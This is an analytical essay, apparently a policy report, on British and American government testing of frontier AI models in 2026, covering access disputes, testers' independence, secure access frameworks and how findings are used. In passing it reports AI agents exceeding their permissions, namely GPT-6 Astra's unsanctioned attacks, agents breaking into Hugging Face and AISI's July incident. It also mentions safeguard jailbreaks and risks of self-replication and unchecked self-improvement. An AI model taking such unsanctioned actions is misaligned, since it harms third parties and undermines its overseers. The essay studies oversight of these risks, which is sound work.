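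The official's claim about every new frontier model also needs a careful reading, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their releases. The policy may have been that Americans should test models first and Britain should follow before launch if time allowed. If so, the length of Britain's wait changed in September.

The American reason makes some sense. A model that finds software flaws quickly is most dangerous in the weeks before anyone repairs them, and a government would naturally want its own systems repaired first. But this is a stronger reason to delay a commercial release abroad than to delay a test in an allied government's laboratory. AISI tests models against simulated networks, and British and American organisations run much of the same software, so a warning from AISI would help protect both.

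The British government did not complain publicly. Its statement said that AISI worked closely with the US government and both companies, and that "no country can tackle [the risks] alone". Officials played down the effect, according to Business Standard, but were more worried in private. The Financial Times had already reported their fear that American AI companies were turning protectionist, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* repeated it alongside a Cabinet Office statement that mentioned Anthropic as a partner. Quiet diplomacy was probably the right choice for a government with no legal power to insist on access.

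AISI kept publishing during the interruption. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, it was able to publish its findings about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks because it already had access to that model.

### October and after

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. That is how long the public knew about the request, which may have been made earlier. For Mythos 5.1, the wait was at least 40 days, counting from its release.

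The next day, Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Google, which makes that model, was not among the companies in Politico's report. Narayan did not name the other models, and The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan attributed his confidence about future access to talks with the US government.

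The best evidence that access returned came from OpenAI in December. The company had released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about five weeks after Narayan's announcement, and AISI had tested a pre-release version. There is less public evidence for Anthropic. According to 10 Downing Street, Andy Burnham spoke to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 28 November about the dangers of AI, but Downing Street didn't specify in its press release which Anthropic models AISI has. AISI plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models, and the results may show whether it has Anthropic's newest ones.

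AISI has not asked for more power in response to the interruption. On the day of Narayan's speech, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a plan to work out safety practices with developers and the US centre, in which it says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

### When a delay is as bad as a refusal

The United States told AISI that it had to wait to test American models, but never that it could not test them. Whether the wait does lasting damage depends largely on how long developers are willing to delay a launch.

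Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before its launch date and gives it to American reviewers on the first day, and AISI can start only when they finish. If they take ten days, AISI has 20 left. If they use the full 30 that the executive order allows, AISI has none, even though nobody has refused it access. The developer could postpone the launch, but it would lose sales every week and would face no penalty for launching on schedule. If the two governments tested in parallel, both could have the model for the full 30 days.

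The effect also depends on how widely the developer releases the model. If AISI misses the early test of a public model, it can still use the model as a customer on launch day. But it loses the chance to get faults fixed before the public can exploit them, and it has to test with the filters on unless the developer helps. With a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1, AISI has to wait past launch day until the developer, or Washington, puts it on the access list. Lord Tarassenko reckons there are three generations of frontier models a year, which would make a 40-day wait about a third of a generation.

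An American rule that puts the country's own testers first creates a further problem. If the US centre does most of the American reviews, AISI has to wait for it to finish, despite having eight times the budget, and the wait grows as the centre gets busier. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, hinted at this problem when he called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". He noted that AISI has more capacity overall than the US centre.

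There are good arguments on the other side. The American government has a fair claim to see American companies' models first, and a short, predictable delay would do AISI little harm. A delay might even help if the centre shared its findings, because AISI could skip the basic tests and look for what the centre had missed. The interruption was also short, and it ended because an ally asked.

The Next Web suggested telling an exception from a policy by checking whether AISI got Anthropic's next frontier model before release and whether OpenAI followed Anthropic's example. The OpenAI result was good for Britain, since AISI had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. The Anthropic result isn't public. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy think tank, didn't think it was worth waiting for. He wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious",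 because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

One interruption that ended is not enough to establish McBride's prediction, though it may turn out to be right. A permanent rule that Britain must wait for the Americans would count as erosion even if AISI eventually received every model, because AISI could test only in whatever time another government left it. Neither government has said whether that rule remained in place after the October talks.

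### Letting testers in securely

Developers would have their own reason to be careful about access even if governments agreed about everything. Each tester is another organisation from which someone could steal a model or the secrets behind it, and a version without safeguards would be especially useful to a thief. In April 2026, two months before the export controls, RUSI published *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which aims to protect against intellectual property theft, tampering with models, and adversaries turning models into weapons. Its first recommendation is that these concerns should not hinder evaluations that matter for safety.

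One proposal is for developers, evaluators and governments to use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box consistently for degrees of access to a model. In common usage, a black-box tester can only enter questions and read answers; a grey-box tester also gets some further information, such as filter scores or safeguard designs; and a white-box tester can examine everything, including the weights. Shared terms would help clarify what "appropriate access" means. They would also let AISI say publicly how much it had seen without revealing a company's secrets.

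These terms describe how much of a model's internals a tester can see, which only partly indicates the danger. GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off is dangerous even if a user can only type questions, while the internal documents for a weak model may be harmless. The framework therefore includes an "Access–Risk Matrix", which matches each level of access to the threats it creates and the protections it needs.

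Hurel and colleagues recommend common security controls, partly technical and partly written into procedures and contracts, and based on three principles:

- *Least privilege*: testers get only what a particular test requires. Zero Energy needed models without safeguards but not their weights.
- *Data minimisation*: testers collect and keep as little sensitive information as possible.
- *Time limits*: access ends when the test does.

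The second principle conflicts with good testing. AISI relies on records of test runs to catch cheating and faulty tools, and it may need to recheck old records when a new kind of failure appears. Time limits also weaken testing because, according to Anthropic, long collaborations find flaws that short visits miss. The framework calls for regular reviews and incident reports, which could be used to adjust rules that prove too strict or too loose.

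Without a common standard, each developer negotiates with governments alone. RUSI argued in June that this makes companies easier to pressure. If several developers had agreed on terms for giving allied testers access to a model, a company could cite those terms when Washington asked it to withhold access. It would still face pressure and be bound by export controls, which no voluntary standard can override.

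Better security at AISI would answer only part of the White House's concern. If American officials feared that the institute might leak a model or lose control of it, sealed test environments and strict limits on access would help. If they wanted American systems repaired before any other government saw what the model could do, AISI's precautions would make no difference. On 1 October, a week into the publicly known interruption, AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work still to do. Its July incident alone justified the changes, and also gave a strong argument to anyone in Washington who doubted that foreign testers could handle these models safely.

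## Independence from politicians and from the companies tested

A testing body with enough money and early access to models can still fail the public if a politician can suppress its findings or a developer can punish it for them. It therefore needs independence from both politicians and developers, and it can have one without the other. An intelligence agency may not care what OpenAI thinks of its findings, but it answers to the president. A firm that OpenAI hires to check its models doesn't answer to the president, but it can lose OpenAI's business over what it finds.

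### Five questions to ask

Pressure is hard to see from outside, since an official who drops a finding after a phone call is unlikely to mention the call. But outsiders can often see the arrangements that make pressure easy, and can ask five questions about them:

- *Who appoints and dismisses the head?* A director whom a politician can remove at will has to think about that politician before publishing anything awkward.
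- *Who sees the results first?* Developers need early warning of a security flaw so that they can fix it, and ministers may need it too. A long head start also gives them time to object.
- *Who may publish?* If staff need permission, the person who gives it decides what the public learns.
- *Who pays?* A body that lives on a developer's money, or on a grant that a minister renews every year, can lose it by giving offence.
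- *Who hires former staff?* Testers who hope to work for a developer next year have a reason to go easy on it this year.

Dismissals and publication are the most useful signs of an institute's independence, because the public can notice when a director is sacked or an institute suddenly stops publishing. Both happened at the US centre in 2026.

### Two directors in four months

Much of what is known about the centre's year comes from unnamed sources in news reports. The table gives the basis for each main event.

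| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns leaves after four days as director | His departure is public; accounts of the motive are second-hand |
| June | White House officials tell the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models | Unnamed sources |
| July | Chris Fall, the next director, resigns | Commerce Department, which gave no reason |
| August | Members of Congress demand explanations | Published letters |
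| 4 October | President Trump picks Jay Clayton to lead a task force on AI | Trump's announcement |
| 12 October | News of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House | Unnamed White House official |
| 8 November | News that staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

Burns was an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign and that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post account that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic.

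A director who comes straight from one of the companies tested has a conflict of interest. The usual remedy is to keep him out of decisions about his old employer, which would have left Burns free to run the rest of the centre's work. Removing him altogether looks more like a judgement on Anthropic than a precaution against bias.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, was a safer choice politically, but his short tenure shows a different difficulty. In June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fall was reportedly the official discussing with Anthropic's executives how to restore access. He was therefore negotiating for the department that had imposed the controls, with a company whose models his staff evaluated. It would be hard to appear neutral in that position, whatever he did.

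Fall resigned in July after three months. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns (Khanna, 2026). The public evidence of an ouster is thinner for Fall than for Burns, because NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration did not disclose why Fall left. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight reignites* counts him as the third testing chief to leave in about a year.

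SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as the lab's acting director. He still held the post on 8 November. A temporary head who also runs a much larger agency is badly placed to resist an instruction from the White House, even if he wants to.

### The public reports stop

The centre's best-known loss of independence came in early June. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had asked it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the president's executive order of 2 June. They said one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, head of the Office of the National Cyber Director. White House officials had also told the centre to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre went on testing models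 and working with other agencies, so the request to stop publishing affected the public more than the government.

The order changed who sees test results first. According to a letter that Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) published on 26 June, the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that its findings help American researchers, and that its work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

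In August, five Democratic senators asked which agencies and officials evaluate models and decide what to restrict, and what part the centre plays, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the removal of the two directors, the deleted announcement and the blocked reports. As members of the minority, he and the senators can't compel an answer, but that changes in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Democratic senator has already joked about how much paper the subpoenas will need.

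The halt was not complete. In July the centre and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on NIST's website. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. That month NIST also published the centre's testbed and incident-handling advice. DualChem, a chemistry test made in partnership with the centre, came out in the autumn under Scale AI's name.

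But the reports on Chinese models had become narrower. Khanna complained that the latest ones left out findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told the centre in its AI Action Plan to research these subjects and publish the results as appropriate. It is difficult to see how leaving them out could have protected a secret, since knowing that a chatbot repeats Beijing's line on Taiwan does not help a hacker.

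Reporting had not resumed by 8 November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press story that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Most likely, reporting generally stopped in June, with a few exceptions in July and none after that. The reason given in June was temporary, but by November the halt had lasted five months, long enough to count as erosion of external oversight.

The public can't easily examine the new testing arrangements either. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office declined to give the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, key documents about them, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

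Some secrecy is sensible, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers, and part of the NSA's expertise is classified. But AISI faces the same problem with the same companies' models, and it publishes success rates and test conditions without the details needed to carry out an attack. The American government could do the same.

A law requiring publication might not be enough. The Pentagon's office for testing new weapons has a legal duty to put its annual reports to Congress online. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), it has nevertheless removed the whole collection from public view, after the defence secretary's cost-cutting reduced its staff by about 74%. A defence official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports.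 The office had far stronger legal protection than the centre has.

### Closer to the president

The centre has been moving closer to the White House since October. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Trump expected the force to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

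The force now does some of the work one might expect of a testing centre. Its first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for developers to report breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems.

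The force also commissioned a report on the risks of AI from the president's council of science and technology advisers. The council's members include David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, who warned in the spring dispute over the centre that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. He may well be right, but his presence makes the council an odd choice if the aim was a disinterested view of how much testing is needed.

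On 12 October, three days before the force met, CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce Department official added that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, in about April. If that is correct and they accepted, White House officials were helping to run the centre before its reports stopped. In November, the two former officials cited by ABC News described the arrangement as informal and didn't say that anyone had moved.

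Some critics in the full version of the Associated Press story worry that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, thinks that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge leaves model safety to executive discretion and secrecy, and sidelines risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The two complaints are in some tension, since a security official may be less inclined than a commerce secretary to favour the industry. Toh's seems better supported, because the orders to stop publishing came from the security side of the administration, and OpenAI was lobbying for the centre to keep its powers.

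Others argue that closeness to the president could give the centre more weight and perhaps more money. While it was further from the president, the White House left it out of the section on AI threats in a national security memo in June, and out of Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, in July. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. Kratsios has also supported a bigger budget. "I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," he told a House hearing in July, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, because testing experts can earn much more in the private sector.

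By November, the centre had gained neither the money nor the influence. Its funding was $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, and it had no permanent director. It is too early to rule out a change, because Congress sets the budget and the reported move was only weeks old.

Both readings could be true. A centre inside the White House might have more money and more say in whether a model is released, but publish nothing. It would then have lost its independence even as its influence grew. People who want the government to stop a dangerous model might accept that, but hospitals, foreign governments and others who relied on the centre's published reports would be worse off.

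Cairncross's office appears in most of these events, and Politico's unnamed sources said the September request to hold new models back from AISI also came from it. If they are right, one White House office interrupted both the American testers' reports and the British testers' access within four months.

### AISI, ministers and Parliament

AISI has no more legal protection than the American centre. It is part of the Cabinet Office, and ministers have already changed its mandate and its parent department without a vote. In practice, though, it has been much freer to publish. On 28 September it described GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, while the White House was holding back newer models and British ministers were trying to avoid offending Washington. It also published an account of its own July incident, including the mistakes that let AI agents reach real people.

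Ministers see some results early. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had the Zero Energy findings only a day or so before the public, and they suited him because he was calling for stronger checks on developers. A harder test of the institute's independence would be a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious flaw in a model that the Cabinet Office had just bought for civil servants. No law would stop a minister from asking the institute to keep quiet about it.

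Parliament should be a check on this, but MPs had trouble even getting a meeting with AISI. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for one in July, for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 7 September Byrne wrote to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, complaining that AISI had not confirmed the request until that week and had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. He copied the letter to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

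The inquiry is about the workforce and AISI's mandate now concentrates on security, which may explain some delay, but not one of nearly two months. The committee chair's complaint is more about accountability and manners than independence, but it was useful because De Zoete's reply that month confirmed that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. Ministers usually refuse to say which models the institute has, so a parliamentary question would probably not have got MPs that answer.

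### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

Three days before Byrne's letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford. Clifford had been the prime minister's AI adviser and had represented the prime minister at the 2023 summit. He chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. By September 2026 he had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as ARIA's chair.

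In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked Narayan what assessment the government had made before letting Clifford keep the post, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing from ARIA to Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusing someone from particular decisions. She requested an answer by 18 September and said she would publish it.

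ARIA does not test frontier models, so the appointment gives Anthropic no direct influence over AISI. It matters to AISI because Clifford knows how British officials think about access, which arguments persuade them and how much they want to stay on good terms with the companies. Anthropic is free to pay for that knowledge. The government can't take it back, but it could require a gap between advising a prime minister on an industry and lobbying for a company in it, and it could refuse to let anyone hold public and private jobs at the same time.

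Staff movement between governments and developers also has advantages. Someone who has trained frontier models knows where a developer would look for problems and where it would prefer not to look. Kratsios told the House hearing that he wanted the centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which implies that they will later leave, presumably for better-paid jobs in the industry. Qualified people are so scarce that a testing body would struggle to recruit good staff if it refused to hire from developers or barred its employees from joining them later.

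More modest rules would cover most of the danger. New staff could sell their shares in AI companies and not test their former employer's models for a year or two, and testers who receive a job offer from a developer could immediately hand over their work on its models to colleagues. These rules don't cover testers who hope for an offer but don't have one. Publishing methods in detail helps with that problem, because other researchers can then spot an unusually lenient test.

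### When a developer can withdraw its models

The Treasury funds AISI, not the developers. The usage credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in October are for a separate biosecurity laboratory. However, developers control AISI's access to unreleased models, because the access agreements are voluntary.

Safety institutes depend less on developers when a model's weights are public. AISI and the US centre could test Kimi K3, an open-weight model, without Moonshot's cooperation, and they were free to say that its safeguards had failed. With an unreleased closed model, AISI can test only what the developer sends. So for the models that matter most, it lacks one part of independence, the freedom to choose what to test.

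AISI may still be free to report what it finds in the models it gets, and the limited evidence is encouraging. The findings of 28 September showed OpenAI's newest model attacking outside software far more often than its older ones, yet OpenAI still gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in mid-November. Anthropic's failure to supply Mythos 5.1 is harder to interpret. The restriction on all foreign organisations explains it better than a wish to punish AISI over its July incident, in which Mythos 5 was behind most of the unsanctioned actions.

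The public sees only the findings that AISI published, so it is hard to tell from this evidence whether its staff ever softened a sentence or dropped a test to keep a developer happy.

Publicity gives AISI some protection. A company that withdrew its models straight after a critical report would appear to have something to hide, and the press would probably notice, as it noticed within days that Mythos 5.1 was missing. But publicity works only if people know which developers are cooperating, and the government's policy of not saying makes it easier to withdraw quietly. Ministers could strengthen AISI at no cost by stating, after each major release, whether the institute had the model beforehand and for how long. AISI could also agree a publication date with the developer before testing starts, so that neither side could delay the results after seeing them.

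The US administration is giving AI companies a larger role in arranging their own scrutiny. On 3 December it met the signatories of the September accord, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies choose and pay these auditors, which raises problems that also affect other private testers. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, had already asked what role government testing plays if companies are encouraged to set up internal evaluations or hire their own evaluators, and the White House has not said.

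Some members of Congress want to stop testing from depending on developers' consent. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to examine a model, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launch, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do this work in place of the government.

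Developers could not withdraw a model from the NSA under this bill, so American testing would become more independent of the companies, but probably less independent of the White House. The NSA is a military intelligence agency, and its director already decides under the June order when to share assessments with researchers. A civilian centre with a legal right to see models and a duty to publish a summary would be more independent of both the companies and the White House. However, the Gottheimer bill gives the access to the NSA, and the House bill on the centre doesn't give it the power to compel anyone.

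## What the findings are used for

Unlike the NSA under the Gottheimer bill, AISI can't make a developer act on its recommendations. A finding can still lead a developer to fix a weakness, ministers and security agencies to prepare for a danger, or researchers and the public to think differently about what AI can do. It can also lead a company or a government to delay, limit or stop a release. The evidence of these effects is best for warnings and publication, because outsiders can see both the finding and the reaction to it.

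### Repairs before release

The broadest claim about AISI's influence comes from a written answer to Parliament of 27 March 2026. In it, Narayan said that AISI's testing had found "a large number" of weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. He did not say how many weaknesses there were, how serious they were or which models had them.

The companies have given better evidence, but about fewer cases. When the US centre's staff turned two flaws in ChatGPT Agent into a working attack in 2025, OpenAI described the flaws publicly and said it had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that year that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had redesigned its safeguards in response instead of just blocking that method. These accounts are believable because companies don't usually publicize flaws in their own products.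 But the companies also chose which cases to describe, and a flaw that was found and fixed reflects well on them.

To check Narayan's claim, an outsider would need AISI's list of the weaknesses it reported and the developers' records of what they changed. Neither has to be public, because a parliamentary committee or the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, could ask to see a sample in confidence.

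Even many repairs would not make a model secure. AISI's staff could still get past every system's safeguards in late 2025, and it is hard to say how much their testing had contributed to the improvement by then. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute thought that differences between systems usually depended on "how much company effort and resource" had gone into their defences. Developers decide how much to spend on those defences, even when outside testers show them where the defences fail.

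### Grok's sexualised images

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, raised an apparent failure of this system in the Commons on 20 May 2026. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced more than 3 million sexualised images, and she said AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented this. She added that even Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, now wanted mandatory vetting, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. Narayan replied that a number of the images were illegal, that the government would enforce the law robustly, and that it was discussing further policy, according to the record on Westminster Brief. He did not mention AISI or say whether it had tested Grok.

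Preventing this was not obviously AISI's job. Kyle had narrowed the institute's remit to security in 2025, but it still included crimes such as child sexual abuse, so sexualised images of children would fall within it, and illegal images of adults arguably would too. Dodds did not say how many of the 3 million fell into either group. Having a remit to study a crime also doesn't oblige AISI to test every product that criminals might use.

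If AISI had tested Grok's image tools and found the problem, it could have told xAI and ministers, but xAI could still have launched the product. Dodds's example is therefore a stronger argument for legal powers than against AISI's testing. Mandatory vetting would have helped only if the law had made sexualised images a reason to refuse a launch. It would also have had to cover later changes, because a company can loosen a filter without releasing a new model.

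### Warnings to ministers and businesses

In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at cyber-attacks than any model it had tested before, and the finding soon led to public warnings. On 15 April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, warned business leaders in an open letter that AI models were becoming capable of work that had previously needed rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). In a separate letter to the Financial Times, Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations to strengthen their basic security (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026).

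Ministers would probably have worried about Mythos Preview even without AISI, since Anthropic had announced the model's abilities itself. AISI added a test result from an organisation with nothing to sell. That matters when a minister asks companies to spend money on defence, because many people suspect AI developers of exaggerating what their models can do.

It is much harder to tell whether the warning made anyone safer. In late November a cyber-attack forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although the investigation was continuing. According to 10 Downing Street, he then ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, seven months after his predecessor's ministers had written to businesses.

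AISI also needs to receive information, and this side of the exchange looks weaker. On 27 March, Narayan answered a question about how the institute receives systematic information on incidents involving autonomous AI in critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies. He described no such system. He wrote that close collaboration with industry enables information-sharing, which means AISI hears about an incident if a company chooses to share it.

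Chi Onwurah returned to the subject on 4 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In the letter to Narayan that UK Parliament published, she questioned Matt Clifford's new job and also asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The rules on reporting affect how well AISI can test models as well as what ministers know, because the institute designed its September test of GPT-6 Astra around what had gone wrong in July.

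### What AISI publishes

Some of the most useful findings in the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 were about biology. According to Transformer, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus from scratch with an AI model's help as with the internet alone. AISI's internal studies also found that novices with a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. These results are more direct evidence of uplift than an exam such as DualChem, because AISI watched people attempt the work.

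AISI wrote in the same report that success rates on its tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It added that models would probably fail under real conditions, and that it had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously. A newspaper that printed the percentages without these caveats would have alarmed its readers more than AISI intended.

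In the DSIT press release, Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called the report the most robust public evidence from any government body on how quickly frontier AI is advancing. She was praising her own institute's work, but she may well be right, since few governments have tested so many models. She is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which gives AISI's findings an unusually direct route to him. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted that the institute took care not to present the report as policy recommendations. This helps AISI stay out of party politics, but it also lets ministers welcome a finding without acting on it.

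At least one published result contributed to the prime minister's argument. In the report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to under five months, and it found that the strongest later models were improving even faster. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described this research as part of the basis for what Burnham told MPs on 30 November.

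Other researchers can use AISI's methods as well as its results. In June 2026 AISI released parts of its evaluation software other than the Inspect toolkit, along with a test called RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether an AI system admits to being one when a user asks. Because universities can use them without access to unreleased models, these tools are among the few products of AISI's work that do not depend on a developer's goodwill.

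### The models ministers won't name

AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to disclose the full scope of its methods and aims, which is reasonable for tests involving weapons. The government usually declines even to say which models the institute has tested, citing commercial and security reasons.

Those reasons are good before a launch. A list of models under test would reveal upcoming releases to competitors and investors, and a developer that expected ministers to mention its next model might hand it over later or not at all. After the launch, everyone knows the model exists, so confirming that AISI tested it would reveal almost nothing to an attacker, though it could embarrass a developer whose model was missing from the list.

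Ministers make exceptions to the policy, as they did for Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon. So far these have mostly been good news, whereas a newspaper revealed that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, then asked Burnham about the newspaper's report in the Commons. The policy did not spare the government an awkward question, and it let a journalist determine when the question came.

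Silence also makes AISI's usefulness harder to judge. Outsiders can't tell whether AISI warned xAI about Grok's images, or even saw the product. If xAI ignored a warning, Dodds's criticism was unfair to the institute. If AISI never saw the product, MPs should have been asking why. One partial remedy would be an annual count of the weaknesses AISI reported, sorted by severity, with the number that developers fixed before launch. It need not name a company or a model, and it would show whether Narayan's "large number" was impressive.

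### Delayed and restricted releases

Britain did not design AISI to stop a release, but companies and the US government delayed or restricted several models in 2026.

| Model | What happened | Who decided | Known reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Offline for all users from 12 June; controls ended on 30 June | US Commerce Department, which barred foreign users; Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone | Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
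| GPT-5.6 | Request for a first release to approved partners only | White House | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Launched in November with stricter controls on cyber work | OpenAI | Risk of misuse; AISI had tested the model |
| Anthropic's latest model | Next stage of development put back six weeks, announced 30 November | Anthropic | To strengthen its safety |

None of these is a documented case of a government evaluation stopping a release by itself. The June order came closest to a government stopping a model, but it was based on a finding by a private company's researchers, and Anthropic had already released both models. AISI's influence is most plausible in the case of GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI did not say that the institute's tests had led to the stricter controls, and OpenAI's own staff had presumably noticed that the model was good at hacking.

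The most recent delay is Anthropic's. Dario Amodei announced it on the day Burnham spoke to MPs, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. The story doesn't link the delay to a government test. The delay affects a stage of development and may or may not change the release date.

The American record may be incomplete, because reviews under the June executive order are partly classified and the US centre has largely stopped publishing its assessments. Officials could have persuaded a company to change or hold back a model without the public hearing about it.

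An absence of blocked releases is also ambiguous, because developers could be fixing every serious problem in time or launching with problems unfixed. The most informative evidence would be the suggested annual count of how often companies launched a model while AISI still considered a weakness serious and unfixed.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's most prominent warning so far was a four-page letter about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems without human involvement, and those systems design better ones in turn. AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". They dated the letter 29 November, and the government published it the next day.

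Much of their evidence came from the developers. According to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia, they cited Anthropic's figures for its own research, in which Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that worked the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days every day, about twelve times as much as at the start of the year. This figure measures how long the agents worked, which could rise much faster than the amount of useful research. Neither company had reported developing a new model entirely without people.

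The directors' argument applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. De Zoete and Burnikell also warned that the first signs of self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relayed a Politico report.

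This is awkward for an institute known for testing models before release. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before launching them, and may never launch some of them. A test timed to a launch would come after the model had helped build its successor. In October AISI had similarly written that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

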